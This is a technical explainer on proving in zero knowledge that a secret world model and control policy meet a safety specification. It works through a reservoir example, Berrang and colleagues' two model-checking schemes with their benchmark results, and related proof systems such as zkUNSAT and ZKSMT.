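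Other proposals are digital. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) applies a neural network to encrypted data, and *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) covers tracking declared warheads as a complement to inspections.

No treaty has used any of these methods. Kowitt and colleagues report that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of warheads under an agreement with another state. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Work continues in PROACTIVE, a joint programme of American laboratories that aims to make treaties on individual warheads possible.

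### From matching objects to proving properties

The warhead protocol has the same order of moves as the sudoku game, and that order also works for a secret world model. With digital data, neutron noise doesn't blur the result, extra rounds take little work, and a host can check its proof in private before sending it.

The statement that the host proves about a warhead does not carry over to the dam. Glaser and colleagues' protocol shows that two objects match, which helps only because the inspector already believes that one of them is a warhead. To use the same method for the dam, the inspector would already have to accept a reference model as accurate and know that the policy is safe under it. But an inspector who had examined such a model would have seen the secret. There is also no obvious counterpart to taking a warhead off a missile, so the host would need another way to show that the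 hidden model is the real one.

Philippe, Barak and Glaser extend zero knowledge beyond matching to any physical property by requiring that the inspector's observations follow the same probability distribution for every object that has the property. An attribute test behind a fully trusted information barrier would meet this requirement, since every object with the agreed attributes turns the light green. For the dam, the property would be that the policy never lets the water rise above 100, and every model with that property would have to look the same to the inspector.

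But a warhead inspection examines the warhead from only a limited number of angles and at a few neutron energies. It assumes, as Philippe and colleagues state, that any significant difference will probably show at some angle and energy. This is reasonable for a lump of metal, because removing half a kilogram of tungsten changes the shadow from many directions. A world model, however, can go wrong in one rare situation and be harmless in all others. If the dam's model allowed an inflow of 25 units on a single day of the year, an inspector who sampled days at random would most likely miss it, and the reservoir could still overtop. A proof of safety therefore has to cover every water level and every inflow that the model allows, as the range "85 or lower" did.

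## Model checking in zero knowledge when every state can be listed

Model checking is a mature method for deciding whether a mathematical description of a system meets a formal specification in every possible run. Engineers use it on chips, communication protocols and control software. Normally the party who wants assurance has to see the whole description. Berrang and colleagues' zero-knowledge model checking lets the host convince the inspector that a system meets a public specification while keeping the system secret.

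Berrang and colleagues have in mind firms that must satisfy regulators or customers, possibly in other jurisdictions, without giving up their intellectual property. In the paper, they thank the Safeguarded AI programme for its support without naming a grant, but the support probably came through ARIA's "Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification" grant, which covers the same subject. That grant went to Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham and Yang Zhang at CISPA, a German centre for information security. According to the University of Birmingham's project page, it runs from April 2025 to the end of September 2026.

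The grant was one of six that followed a call for proposals in October 2024, with £3.4 million to share among the teams. In that call, ARIA asked for open-source results because its tools should eventually support a "global assurance mechanism" through which many parties can check that AI systems comply with internationally agreed norms.

### What the host hides

The secret object is a transition system, which has a set of states, the states in which a run may start, and the transitions, which are pairs $(s, s')$ such that the system can move from $s$ to $s'$ in one step. Berrang and colleagues hide the starting states and the transitions. The set of states and the meaning of each state are public. For the dam, the inspector would know that the water can stand at any level from 0 to 120, but not which level can follow which.

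The host publishes a safety certificate, commits to the secret parts, and proves that the certificate is valid for the system behind the commitment.

The scheme is simple because the certificate is public. Both sides can work out which transitions would make the certificate invalid, so the host only has to show that its system contains none of them. But the certificate may reveal something about the system, as the range "85 or lower" did about the dam's greatest inflow.

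Earlier privacy-preserving model checkers used secure multi-party computation, in which the two sides exchange messages throughout the calculation. With a zero-knowledge proof, the host does the work once and sends the result.

### Merging the world model and the policy

To use the scheme for a world model, the host must first merge the model with the policy, a step the paper by Berrang and colleagues does not include.

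Write the world model $W$ as a set of triples $(s, a, s')$, each meaning that action $a$ in state $s$ can lead to state $s'$. The policy $\pi$ picks one action in every state. Together they give a transition system with the transitions

$$T_\pi = \{(s, s') : (s, \pi(s), s') \in W\}.$$

At level 79 the dam's policy releases nothing and the model allows an inflow of 0 to 6, so the possible next levels are 79 to 85. At level 80 the policy releases 20, so the possible next levels are 60 to 66. Listing the next levels for every level gives the complete system. This also works when the policy is a neural network, as long as the states are few enough to list, because one can run the network once on each state and record its action.

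Composing a policy with a world model is routine in the verification of AI policies. ARIA describes the certificates its theory teams work towards as arguments that a controller composed with a world model satisfies its specification. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, composed a treatment policy with a model of intensive-care patients with sepsis, built from about 17,000 patient records. The model has 717 states, 25 possible treatments and 112,821 transitions. Once a trained neural network had fixed the treatment in each state, 35,045 transitions remained, which an ordinary model checker could analyse.

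The merged system is faithful only if the policy depends on nothing but the current state. If the policy has memory, that memory must be included in the state, which multiplies the number of states.

The transitions also record only what can happen, not how likely it is. In the sepsis model, the best possible treatment saves 87.5% of patients. A doctor would want a proof of that number, but with the scheme of Berrang and colleagues one could only try to prove that no patient ever dies, which is false in this model.

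### Invariants and ranking functions

For "the reservoir never overtops", the certificate can be an invariant, such as the set of levels up to 85. Other specifications require progress. For example, operators may want to know that if a sensor fails, the system can't stay in its emergency mode forever. An invariant can't show that, because the system could cycle through states in the set forever without leaving emergency mode.

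A ranking function can show that the waiting has to end. It assigns a whole number to each state so that the number falls with every step spent waiting, and whole numbers can't fall below zero.

Berrang and colleagues illustrate this with a computer that tries to open a connection. It sends a request and waits a random time for the answer. If none comes, it tries again with a longer range of waiting times, and it gives up after three attempts. While the computer waits, its rank is

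$$V = 513 - 256 \cdot \text{done} + \text{delay},$$

where "done" counts the completed attempts and "delay" is the time still to wait. Each tick of the clock lowers the delay, and so the rank, by 1. A new attempt subtracts 256 and adds a fresh delay of at most 255, so the rank still falls by at least 1. The computer therefore can't wait forever, whatever random times it draws.

To treat all such specifications alike, both sides translate the specification into a small machine called a Büchi automaton, which runs alongside the system. Some of its steps carry a mark. A run of the system violates the specification exactly when the automaton can follow it and take marked steps infinitely often. The ranking function $V(s, q)$ then assigns a whole number or infinity to each combination of a system state $s$ and an automaton state $q$, under three conditions:

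- every combination in which a run can start has a finite value;
- no step from a finite value leads to a higher one;
- every marked step from a finite value leads to a strictly lower one.

The number at the start of a run is finite and can fall by at most that amount, so the run contains only finitely many marked steps and can't violate the specification.

An invariant is the special case with only two values, 0 for states inside the set and infinity for states outside it. The first condition then means that every run starts inside the set, and the second means that no run leaves it. For a specification of the form "the disaster never happens", the automaton takes marked steps only after the disaster, so the third condition adds no further restriction.

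### Listing the forbidden transitions

Each condition on a step has the form "if the system has the transition $(s, s')$, then the values of $V$ compare in the right way". The first half is secret, but anyone can check the second half because $V$ and the automaton are public. Berrang and colleagues therefore use the contrapositive. Both sides list every conceivable pair of states whose values compare in the wrong way, whether or not the real system has that transition. The host must then prove that none of the listed pairs is a transition of its system. A second list contains the states in which no run may start.

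For example, a model of a reservoir might have four states: low (0), medium (1), high (2) and flood (3). The system starts in state 0, and the certificate is the invariant set {0, 1, 2}. Of the 4 × 4 = 16 conceivable transitions, three lead out of the set.

| From | To 0 | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | hidden | hidden | hidden | proved absent |
| 1 | hidden | hidden | hidden | proved absent |
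| 2 | hidden | hidden | hidden | proved absent |
| 3 | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden |

The host proves that (0,3), (1,3) and (2,3) are absent, and that no run starts in 3. The other 13 entries stay hidden, including the bottom row, because what happens after a flood doesn't matter if the system never reaches one. Each hidden entry could be a transition or not, so $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ different sets of transitions fit what the inspector has learned. The inspector also doesn't learn that the system starts in 0, because a start in 1 or 2 would pass too.

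The dam has levels 0 to 120, so there are 121 × 121 = 14,641 possible transitions. The certificate "85 or lower" rules out the 86 × 35 = 3,010 transitions that lead from a level inside that range to one above it. The inspector learns nothing new from most of these, since nobody expects an empty reservoir to fill in a day. The informative ones start and end near the top of the range, such as the step from 79 to 86.

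### Proving that a hidden polynomial is zero

Berrang and colleagues pack all the transitions into one polynomial and prove all the absences at once. The host could instead prove each absence separately, but millions of proofs would be unwieldy.

In the four-state example, give the pair $(s, s')$ the number $4s + s'$, so that the 16 pairs have the numbers 0 to 15. The host computes a polynomial $p$ that equals 1 at the number of every real transition and 0 at the number of every other pair. Such a polynomial always exists, with degree at most 15. The three forbidden pairs have the numbers 3, 7 and 11, so the host has to prove that

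$$p(3) = p(7) = p(11) = 0.$$

A polynomial is zero at these three points exactly when the product $Z(X) = (X-3)(X-7)(X-11)$ divides it without remainder. The host can therefore prove the claim by showing that there is a polynomial $h$ with

$$p(X) = h(X)\, Z(X).$$

If the system contained the transition (1,3), $p(7)$ would be 1 while the right-hand side would be 0 at 7, so no $h$ would satisfy the equation. An honest host finds $h$ by long division. This $h$ has degree at most 12, so it has 13 coefficients, as many as the table has hidden entries.

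The inspector must be able to check this equation without seeing $p$ or $h$. Berrang and colleagues use a commitment scheme that Aniket Kate, Gregory Zaverucha and Ian Goldberg published in 2010, usually called KZG. It works as follows:

1. A setup procedure draws a secret number $\tau$ and publishes its powers in an encoded form. Anyone can use the encoded powers to compute the encoded value of a polynomial at $\tau$, but nobody can recover $\tau$ from them.
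2. The host commits to $p$ by publishing the encoded value $p(\tau)$, with random masking so that it reveals nothing about $p$.
3. The host divides $p$ by $Z$ and sends the encoded value $h(\tau)$, again with masking.
4. The inspector computes $Z(\tau)$ in encoded form from the public list, and checks that $p(\tau) = h(\tau)\,Z(\tau)$. The encoding allows one multiplication of hidden values, which is enough for this check.

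Checking the equation at one point is enough because two different polynomials of degree $d$ can agree at no more than $d$ points. The arithmetic uses a finite number system so large that a random $\tau$ is almost certainly not one of those points. A cheating prover can't make the two sides agree at $\tau$ without knowing its value. Anyone who knows $\tau$ can forge proofs, so the scheme needs a trusted setup.

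The same method handles the starting states, using a second polynomial. The proof consists of two encoded values, called group elements, however many states the system has. Its size is around a hundred bytes in common implementations.

### An agreed policy and an empty world

If the host commits to the merged system, the inspector has no evidence that the agreed policy went into it. The host could instead commit to the world model itself, with one point for every triple $(s, a, s')$, and prove that the polynomial is zero at $(s, \pi(s), s')$ for each forbidden pair. Berrang and colleagues did not build this version, but it needs no new cryptography. The inspector works out $\pi(s)$ from the public policy, so the host can't substitute a more cautious policy in the proof. The same commitment could also be used for many policies, so the host would not have to make a new one after every software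 update. However, this approach multiplies the number of points by the number of actions.

A more serious gap is that the checks show only that certain transitions are absent, not that any are present. A host could commit to the polynomial that is zero everywhere, which describes a world with no transitions, and pass every check. This resembles the empty containers that worried the Sandia panel. The host could add a proof that every state has at least one successor, which would exclude the empty world but not a false model with a plausible number of transitions, such as a model of a river where it never rains.

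### How far the scheme goes

Berrang and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on three kinds of system: the connection protocol described above, DHCP (the protocol by which a computer obtains a network address), and a scheduler that gives several processes their turns. Every specification required some form of progress, for example that no process waits forever for its turn. The tests ran on a rented cloud machine with 32 virtual processors and 64 gigabytes of memory, with a two-hour time limit. The table shows three of the runs.

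| System | States | Forbidden entries listed | Listing | Setup | Host's proof | Inspector's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection, small | about 390 | about 14,000 | 14 s | 3 s | 2 s | 0.16 s |
| Network address | about 3,600 | about 4.2 million | 31 min | 3 min | 1 min | 38 s |
| Connection, large | about 6,200 | about 3.7 million | 65 min | 10 min | out of memory | not run |

The practical limit is therefore close to $2^{12}$ states, or about 4,000. Berrang and colleagues recommend the scheme for small systems such as hardware controllers and early protocol designs. Its great advantage there is that it assumes nothing about the system's structure, so the transitions need not follow any pattern.

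The inspector has to do more than check the short proof. For the network-address protocol, the check took 38 seconds, but the inspector also has to draw up the list of forbidden entries, which took 31 minutes. The inspector does this because they would not know whether a list supplied by the host was complete.

Running time depends on more than the number of states. Listing the forbidden entries took 33 minutes for a five-process scheduler with about 1,200 states, but 4 minutes for a network-address example of nearly the same size. One likely reason is that the search also runs over the states of the automaton, so a more complicated specification takes longer.

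Part of the delay comes from the prototype's listing program, which is written in Python, a slow language for such work. But a program a hundred times faster could handle only ten times as many states in the same time, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of states. When the connection protocol grew to eight times as many states, the listing time rose from 57 seconds to 65 minutes, a factor of 68, close to the expected 64. The host's polynomial also grows with the square of the number of states, and in the large example the host ran out of memory.

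Judged by size alone, the sepsis model would fit, because its 717 states and 25 treatments give 12.9 million triples, fewer than the 16.8 million pairs of a system with $2^{12}$ states. But even a modest engineering problem can be too large. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) models the upkeep of three road bridges over 20 years, with a condition from 0 to 9 for each bridge and a shared repair budget. This model has 156,579 states, 38 times the limit. If $2^{12}$ states take an hour, listing its pairs would take about 1,460 hours, or two months.

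Gross reduces the problem by building only the states that a given policy can reach. For computing the probability that a bridge fails, 27,856 states were enough, which would take two days by the same estimate. But the set of states must be public, so a host with a secret world model who published only the reachable states would reveal which situations can occur in that model.

Now suppose there are six reservoirs instead of one, each with a hundred possible levels. Together they have $100^6 = 10^{12}$ states, or about $2^{40}$. The number of pairs is $2^{80}$, roughly $10^{24}$. Compared with $2^{12}$ states, the work grows by a factor of

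$$\left(\frac{2^{40}}{2^{12}}\right)^2 = 2^{56},$$

so at an hour for $2^{12}$ states the listing would take about eight trillion years. No foreseeable computer closes such a gap, and six water levels are a very small part of what a world model for an advanced AI system would have to describe.

Model checkers often handle large systems by merging similar states, a technique called abstraction. For the dam, three states are enough: low (below 80), high (80 to 100) and flooded (above 100). From low, the level reaches at most 85, which is high. From high, the policy releases 20 and at most 6 flows in, so the level ends between 60 and 86, which is low or high. The host would only have to prove that there is no transition from low or high to flooded. If three states were enough for each of the six reservoirs, the combined system would have $3^6 = 729$ states, well within the limit. The coarse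 table also reveals less of the secret, because it no longer shows that the greatest inflow is 6.

But the host would then have committed to the coarse table, not the river model. The inspector would also need a proof that the table covers the model, meaning that every move the river model allows appears in the table. If the host can describe its model only as a list of transitions, that proof has to go through all $10^{12}$ states again. The host can avoid this only if the model's rules are regular enough to handle all the states at once with algebra.

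## Model checking in zero knowledge when the model is a set of linear rules

An engineer would usually describe a reservoir with rules such as "with the gates shut, the level rises by at most 6 a day", which covers every level at once, rather than list which level can follow which. The second scheme of Berrang and colleagues works with such rules directly. In their tests, it handled a model with about two million states, while their first scheme reached its limit at about 4,000.

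The host writes the model in whole-number variables. Each rule is a set of linear inequalities between today's values and tomorrow's, so it may add variables and multiply them by fixed numbers, but may not multiply one variable by another. If $x$ is today's level and $x'$ tomorrow's, the dam and its policy together need two rules:

- gates shut: $x \le 79$ and $0 \le x' - x \le 6$;
- gates open: $x \ge 80$ and $-20 \le x' - x \le -14$.

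A step is possible if it satisfies every inequality in at least one rule. Another set of inequalities describes the levels at which the system may start. The host commits to the numbers in all these inequalities and keeps them secret. The inspector knows what the variables mean and learns roughly how many rules there are, because each rule adds to the proof.

The safety certificate is still a public ranking function, but it must now be piecewise linear. It divides the possible states into regions with straight boundaries and gives each region either a linear formula for the rank or the value infinity. The inspector uses an ordinary solver, without any cryptography, to confirm that the regions don't overlap, that they cover every possible state, and that the rank is never negative.

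### Farkas' lemma

Each remaining condition says that no step can satisfy both the secret inequalities of a rule and some public inequalities that describe a violation.

Take a model with one secret rule, that the level rises by at most 2 per step. The public claim is that from a level of 7 or lower, the next level never reaches 10. A counterexample would have to satisfy three inequalities:

$$
\begin{aligned}
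x' - x &\le 2 && \text{(secret rule)}\\
x &\le 7 && \text{(public)}\\
-x' &\le -10 && \text{(public: the next level is at least 10)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding them cancels the variables on the left and gives $2 + 7 - 10 = -1$ on the right. The result, "0 is at most −1", is false, so no counterexample exists.

In other cases the inequalities need different weights before the variables cancel. These weights, called multipliers, can't be negative, because a negative one would reverse its inequality. Farkas' lemma states that if a set of linear inequalities has no common solution, even in fractions, then some choice of non-negative multipliers leads to a contradiction of this kind. The host can therefore replace a claim about every possible step with a claim that a few numbers exist, which in the example are 1, 1 and 1.

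In general, write the secret inequalities as $Ay \le b$ and the public ones as $Gy \le h$, where $y$ contains the values before and after the step. The host needs lists of non-negative multipliers $\lambda$ and $\mu$ such that

$$A^{\mathsf T}\lambda + G^{\mathsf T}\mu = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad b^{\mathsf T}\lambda + h^{\mathsf T}\mu < 0.$$

The equation makes the variables cancel, and the inequality makes the right-hand side negative.

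The multipliers have to stay secret too. If the inspector saw that the multipliers in the example were all 1, it could add the two public inequalities, get $x - x' \le -3$, and conclude that the secret rule caps $x' - x$ at some number below 3, which is almost the whole secret.

For the dam, the certificate is the range "85 or lower", so a violation is a step from 85 or lower to 86 or higher. With the gates shut, the host adds $x \le 79$, $x' - x \le 6$ and $-x' \le -86$, and again gets "0 is at most −1". With the gates open, it adds $x \le 85$, $x' - x \le -14$ and $-x' \le -86$, and gets "0 is at most −15". These two sums replace the first scheme's list of 3,010 forbidden transitions. If the host measured the level in thousandths of a unit, that list would grow to about three billion transitions, but the host would still need only two sums.

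Checking multipliers is also much easier than finding them. *Helly systems and certificates in optimization* (2021) points out that the checker only has to multiply and add, while finding an answer requires a sophisticated algorithm. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) uses lists of multipliers so that others can check the results of optimisation software.

Berrang and colleagues believe they are the first to build a zero-knowledge proof around this kind of duality, but their work has close precedents. *A Verifiable Multiparty Computation Solver for the Assignment Problem* (2022), written with air traffic management in mind, proves that a hidden assignment is the best possible by also proving facts about a hidden solution of the dual problem. In *Efficient Representation of Numerical Optimization Problems for SNARKs*, Angel, Blumberg and colleagues present Otti, a compiler that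 translates linear optimisation problems into a form suitable for zero-knowledge proofs. Berrang and colleagues' newer step is to use duality to show that a secret system behaves safely over time.

### A public policy, and the empty world again

Berrang and colleagues treat the whole system as secret. But their conditions already have a secret part and a public part, and an agreed policy could go into the public part. Let $u$ be the amount of water released. The secret rule about the river is then

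$$x' - x + u \le 6,$$

and the policy contributes the public facts that $u = 0$ when $x \le 79$ and $u = 20$ when $x \ge 80$. With the gates shut, the host adds the secret rule to $-u \le 0$, $x \le 79$ and $-x' \le -86$, and the total is again "0 is at most −1". As before, the inspector fills in the policy itself. This extension goes beyond the paper, and it suits only policies that consist of a manageable number of linear pieces.

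A host could still commit to an empty world, for example with the single rule "0 is at most −1", which no step satisfies. It could pass every condition by giving this rule the multiplier 1 and all public inequalities the multiplier 0. Requiring the host to prove that some move is always possible again prevents this. In the example whose only rule is "rises by at most 2", staying at the same level is always allowed, and the host could prove that with multipliers too.

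### Range proofs

The host now has to prove facts about sums and products of hidden numbers. The scheme uses Pedersen commitments. Multiplying two of these gives a commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers, so the inspector can add hidden numbers, or multiply them by public ones, without seeing them. Multiplying a secret coefficient by a secret multiplier is harder, so Berrang and colleagues use an existing zero-knowledge protocol for matrix multiplication.

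The arithmetic takes place in a finite field. There the numbers run from 0 to $p-1$ for some prime $p$ and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock. This gives a cheat an opening. Suppose $p$ is 101, so that 100 and −1 are the same number, and suppose the level can really rise by 5 in a step. It can then go from 7 to 12, and the claim that it never reaches 10 is false. The host chooses the multipliers 50, 50 and 50. The variables cancel as before, and the right-hand side is

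$$50 \times (5 + 7 - 10) = 100,$$

which counts as −1 in this field. The host seems to have derived a contradiction, although ordinary arithmetic gives only the harmless statement that 0 is at most 100.

Keeping the numbers small enough prevents any sum from wrapping around. In this example, if the multipliers could be at most 10, the right-hand side could be at most 20. Berrang and colleagues use a prime with 255 binary digits and limit the multipliers and secret coefficients to about four billion ($2^{32}$) in size. The relevant sums then stay below about $2^{74}$, which is far too small to wrap around.

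Because these numbers are hidden, the host needs range proofs to show that each lies within the limit. In one simple method, the host commits to 32 binary digits for each number. It then proves that each digit $d$ satisfies $d(d-1) = 0$, which only 0 and 1 do, and that the digits add up to the hidden number when weighted by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. This shows that the number is less than $2^{32}$.

The scheme uses a compact kind of range proof called a Bulletproof, designed to hide the amounts in Bitcoin payments. In *Bulletproofs*, Bünz, Bootle and colleagues report that a proof for a number with $n$ binary digits contains $2\log_2(n) + 9$ elements, which is 19 for 32 digits. One proof can cover many numbers and grows only slowly as more are added. Bulletproofs need no trusted setup, according to Stanford University's *Bulletproofs*, but the matrix commitments in the scheme of Berrang and colleagues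 do.

A range proof also shows that the right-hand side is negative. The host proves that

$$-b^{\mathsf T}\lambda - h^{\mathsf T}\mu - 1$$

lies between 0 and the limit. For the rule "rises by at most 2" the value is $-2 + 3 - 1 = 0$, which passes. If the level could rise by 3, the value would be −1, which appears in the field as the enormous number $p - 1$ and fails.

These restrictions can prevent an honest host from proving something true. Farkas' lemma may give fractions as multipliers, and turning them into whole numbers can push them over the limit. Also, some conditions are true only because the variables are whole numbers. For example, $2x = 2z + 1$ has no solution in whole numbers but many in fractions, so no multipliers can refute it. Other kinds of certificate exist for such cases, but *Helly systems and certificates in optimization* notes that their size need not stay polynomial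 in the size of the problem. Neither difficulty lets a false claim through, and a host that runs into one can look for a different ranking function.

### Folding thousands of conditions into one

A realistic system produces hundreds or thousands of conditions, and each needs its own proof that certain products are correct. The current version of the scheme uses a technique called folding to combine these products.

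Suppose the host has two products to prove, $A_1\lambda_1 = \alpha_1$ and $A_2\lambda_2 = \alpha_2$. It combines them using a random number $r$:

$$(A_1 + rA_2)(\lambda_1 + r\lambda_2) = A_1\lambda_1 + r\,(A_1\lambda_2 + A_2\lambda_1) + r^2 A_2\lambda_2.$$

The first and last terms on the right are the two original products. The middle one is a cross term that mixes the two conditions. It has no meaning by itself, but the equation doesn't balance without it, so the host commits to it before learning $r$ and then gives a single proof for the combined product. If either original product is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials in $r$, so they agree for at most two values of $r$ out of about $2^{255}$.

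The host computes the random number $r$ itself, so no second computer has to supply it. To do this, the host applies a hash function, which turns any data into an unpredictable-looking number, to the commitments it has already made. Changing a commitment changes $r$, so the host can't pick a convenient $r$ and then fit its commitments to it. The inspector repeats the calculation to check $r$.

With three conditions, the choice of powers matters. If the host weights them by $r^0$, $r^1$ and $r^2$, the second product and the cross term between the first and third both appear with $r^2$. The inspector cannot check what a cross term contains, so a cheat could choose this one to cancel an error in the second product. The weights $r^0$, $r^1$ and $r^3$ avoid the problem because the real products then appear with the powers 0, 2 and 6, and the cross terms with 1, 3 and 4.

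In general, the list of powers must contain no three equally spaced numbers. Berrang and colleagues build such a list by writing 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary and reading the digits in base 3. This gives 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13 and so on.

The host can't fold the range proofs this way, because a random mixture of multipliers looks random and would fail any range check. It keeps the range proofs for each condition separate, though one large Bulletproof can cover many of them.

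To fold $N$ conditions at once, the host computes $N(N-1)$ mixed products, which is about 8 million for 2,847 conditions and 1.5 billion for 38,427. The number of cross terms to commit to also grows faster than $N$. The host can fold in smaller batches, which reduces the number of cross terms but requires more separate proofs.

### Results

Berrang and colleagues tested this scheme on the same machine and the same three kinds of system as the first one.

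| System | States | Conditions | Host's proof | Inspector's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection, small | about 390 | 260 | 1 min | 10 s |
| Connection, large | about 6,200 | 260 | 1 min | 10 s |
| Network address, short waits | about 1,100 | 1,649 | 15 min | 2 min |
| Network address, long waits | about 114,000 | 1,649 | 15 min | 2 min |
| Network address, largest | about 2 million | 2,847 | 25 min | 3 min |
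| Scheduler, five processes | about 1,200 | 38,427 | out of memory | not run |

The large connection model, on which the first scheme ran out of memory, took a minute. In the network-address protocol, longer waiting times multiplied the number of states by a hundred but didn't change the running time, because they altered only the numbers in the rules. The solver took between 3 seconds and about half a minute to find the multipliers in most of these runs.

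An earlier version of the paper, which did not use folding, reported times of five minutes for a small connection model and just under an hour for the largest network-address model. Both are now more than twice as fast, though other changes to the program may have contributed.

The scheduler, by contrast, has few states, which suits the first scheme, but it has many rules and needs a complicated certificate. At the speed of the largest successful run, about 114 conditions a minute, its proof would have taken between five and six hours even with enough memory. The first scheme also suits very small systems, and it proved a 32-state connection model in 0.02 seconds.

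### What a detailed model would cost

Suppose the model has $n$ rules, and the certificate has $m$ regions with a finite rank and $l$ with an infinite one. If the automaton for the specification has $k$ steps and $k_0$ starting states, the number of conditions is

$$l\,k_0 + n\,m\,l\,k + n\,m^2 k.$$

The first term covers the starting states. The second covers steps that might lead from a finite rank to an infinite one. The last covers steps between finite ranks, where the rank has to fall or at least not rise. This last term contains $m^2$ because a step can begin in any finite region and end in any other, and the formulas for the rank may differ. Doubling the number of finite regions therefore quadruples this part of the work.

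The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, which helps a lot when a model has large numbers in it but much less when it has many interacting parts. The six reservoirs that the first scheme couldn't handle show both effects. Each reservoir's gates are either open or shut, so a day's step for all six has $2^6 = 64$ cases, and each case needs its own rule. With the certificate "every reservoir is at 85 or lower", the host has to show for each rule that none of the six levels can leave its range. That makes $64 \times 6 = 384$ main conditions for each step of the automaton, which the prototype can handle.

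With 20 reservoirs, however, there are about a million rules and 21 million such conditions. At the measured speed, the host's machine would need about four months to produce the proof, and checking it would take about two weeks. Splitting the batches among more machines would help, but each additional reservoir doubles the number of rules. The host can avoid the problem by proving each reservoir safe separately, but only if the reservoirs don't affect one another. Those on a single river do, and a world model for an advanced AI system is useful mainly because it describes such interactions.

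General-purpose proof systems, which can prove that any given program ran correctly, don't obviously require less computation. Berrang and colleagues estimate that proving an explicit search through about 100,000 states would take hundreds of millions of equations. Their scheme proves only that the certificate is valid, so a long search for the certificate doesn't make the proof more work.

### Models the scheme excludes

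The linear format excludes any rule that multiplies two changing quantities. A turbine's power depends on the flow of water times the height it falls, so a model of the dam's electricity output is nonlinear. The host could replace the true relation with many linear pieces and a safety margin, but every piece adds rules. Polynomial rules have a counterpart to Farkas multipliers that semidefinite programming can find. The compiler by Angel and colleagues supports semidefinite programming, so it might be a starting point for an extension to polynomial rules.

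Continuous quantities don't fit directly either. The scheme translates "not at most 85" as "at least 86", which is correct only for whole numbers because it leaves out levels such as 85.5. A host could measure the water in millimetres and loosen its rules enough to cover the rounding. The inspector would then also need a reason to believe that the rounded model covers the original.

A neural network can meet the linear requirement and still need too many rules to check in practice. In a common design, each neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so the whole network is piecewise linear. But 50 such neurons can be on or off in up to $2^{50}$ combinations, about a million billion, and each possible combination could need its own rule. Berrang and colleagues say that their method covers neural networks in principle but would probably produce an intractable number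 of conditions for them, and they leave better techniques to future work.

Finally, like the transitions in the first scheme, the rules leave out probabilities. They can't express that the river brings more than 6 units a day about once in a century, which is how a hydrologist would normally describe a flood.

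## Hidden proofs of theorems and probabilistic models

Both of Berrang and colleagues' schemes check only one kind of argument, a ranking function. A general proof checker accepts any argument written in permitted steps, so in principle it can handle models with real numbers, probabilities and many interacting parts. Researchers have built three systems that run such a checker in zero knowledge: zkUNSAT for plain true-or-false logic, ZKSMT for logic with whole-number arithmetic, and zkPi for Lean, a language in which mathematicians and engineers write computer-checked proofs.

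### Refuting a formula step by step

zkUNSAT and ZKSMT prove safety by contradiction. The host writes a formula stating that the system follows its rules and that a disaster happens anyway. If the formula has no solution, the disaster is impossible. A program called a solver can search for a refutation, a list of steps that ends in a contradiction. For the dam, a very coarse formula might contain five statements:

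1. If the water is high, the gates are open.
2. If the gates are open, the level falls.
3. If the level falls, there is no flood.
4. The water is high.
5. There is a flood.

Statements 1 and 4 imply that the gates are open. Together with 2, this implies that the level falls, and 3 then implies that there is no flood, which contradicts 5. Each step uses a rule called resolution, which derives "A or B" from "A or p" and "B or not p". Statement 2 fits this pattern when written as "the gates are not open, or the level falls".

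Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge*, turn these steps into algebra. Every basic claim gets a number, and so does its negation. Let "open" be 2, "not open" 12 and "falls" 3. A statement then becomes a polynomial that is zero at the numbers of its claims, so "not open, or falls" becomes $(X-12)(X-3)$. To check that this statement and "open" together imply "falls", one checks two divisions:

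- $(X-2)$ divides $(X-3)(X-2)$;
- $(X-12)(X-3)$ divides $(X-3)(X-12)$.

In each line, the polynomial on the left is a premise, and the one on the right is the conclusion multiplied by the claim that cancelled out. The host commits to the quotients, and the inspector checks the resulting equations at a random point. The host stores all the statements in a committed memory and fetches premises from secret addresses, so the inspector doesn't learn which statements a step used. The inspector does learn the number of steps and the largest number of claims in any statement.

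Luo and colleagues tested zkUNSAT on software such as drivers for Intel cryptography hardware, USB network links and Windows floppy disks. Each driver took less than five minutes. The longest successful run, for a floating-point program, took about three hours, and a refutation with 600,000 steps exhausted the machine's 64 gigabytes of memory. For some formulas, an ordinary solver needed more than three minutes to find that there was no solution, while zkUNSAT checked a known refutation in about five seconds.

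These results cover only runs of limited length, because the formulas followed each loop in a driver for 6 to 26 rounds. A formula that describes 26 days at the dam does not cover day 27. An invariant removes this limit, because the host only has to refute the claim that the level is 85 or lower on one day and 86 or higher on the next.

### Adding arithmetic

In plain logic, a water level has to be written out in binary, digit by digit. *ZKSMT*, by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, works with whole numbers directly. "SMT" stands for satisfiability modulo theories, which means logic combined with the rules of a subject such as arithmetic. Their system accepts Farkas' lemma as a rule, so it can use the same weighted sums as Berrang and colleagues' second scheme.

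ZKSMT works like a small processor whose instructions are rules of proof. One hidden table holds every expression in the proof and another holds the steps. For each step, the processor

- fetches the conclusion and the premises from the tables;
- checks that the rule really leads from the premises to the conclusion;
- checks that every premise has a lower step number than the conclusion, which rules out circular arguments.

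ZKSMT checks all the uses of one rule together, then all the uses of the next, because choosing secretly among dozens of rules at every step would be slow. This reveals how often the proof uses each rule, but not the order in which it uses them. A final check confirms that no step was skipped.

On formulas from the test suite of Boogie, a software verification tool, most proofs took a few seconds and the longest took 39. The largest successful proof had 200,000 steps and took about three hours. Proofs about larger programs could exceed that size, since even proving that a six-line program never writes outside an array took 1,041 steps. ZKSMT does not yet support quantifiers ("for every", "there exists") or arrays.

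General logic helps most when a model has many parts. For a river with 20 reservoirs, Berrang and colleagues' format needs about a million rules, one for each combination of open and shut gates. But if each reservoir's level depends only on its own gates and those of the next dam upstream, a logical proof can treat the reservoirs one at a time, with at most four cases each and 80 in total. This assumes that the policy has an invariant that can be checked separately for each reservoir. There would be no such advantage in a model where every part affects every other.

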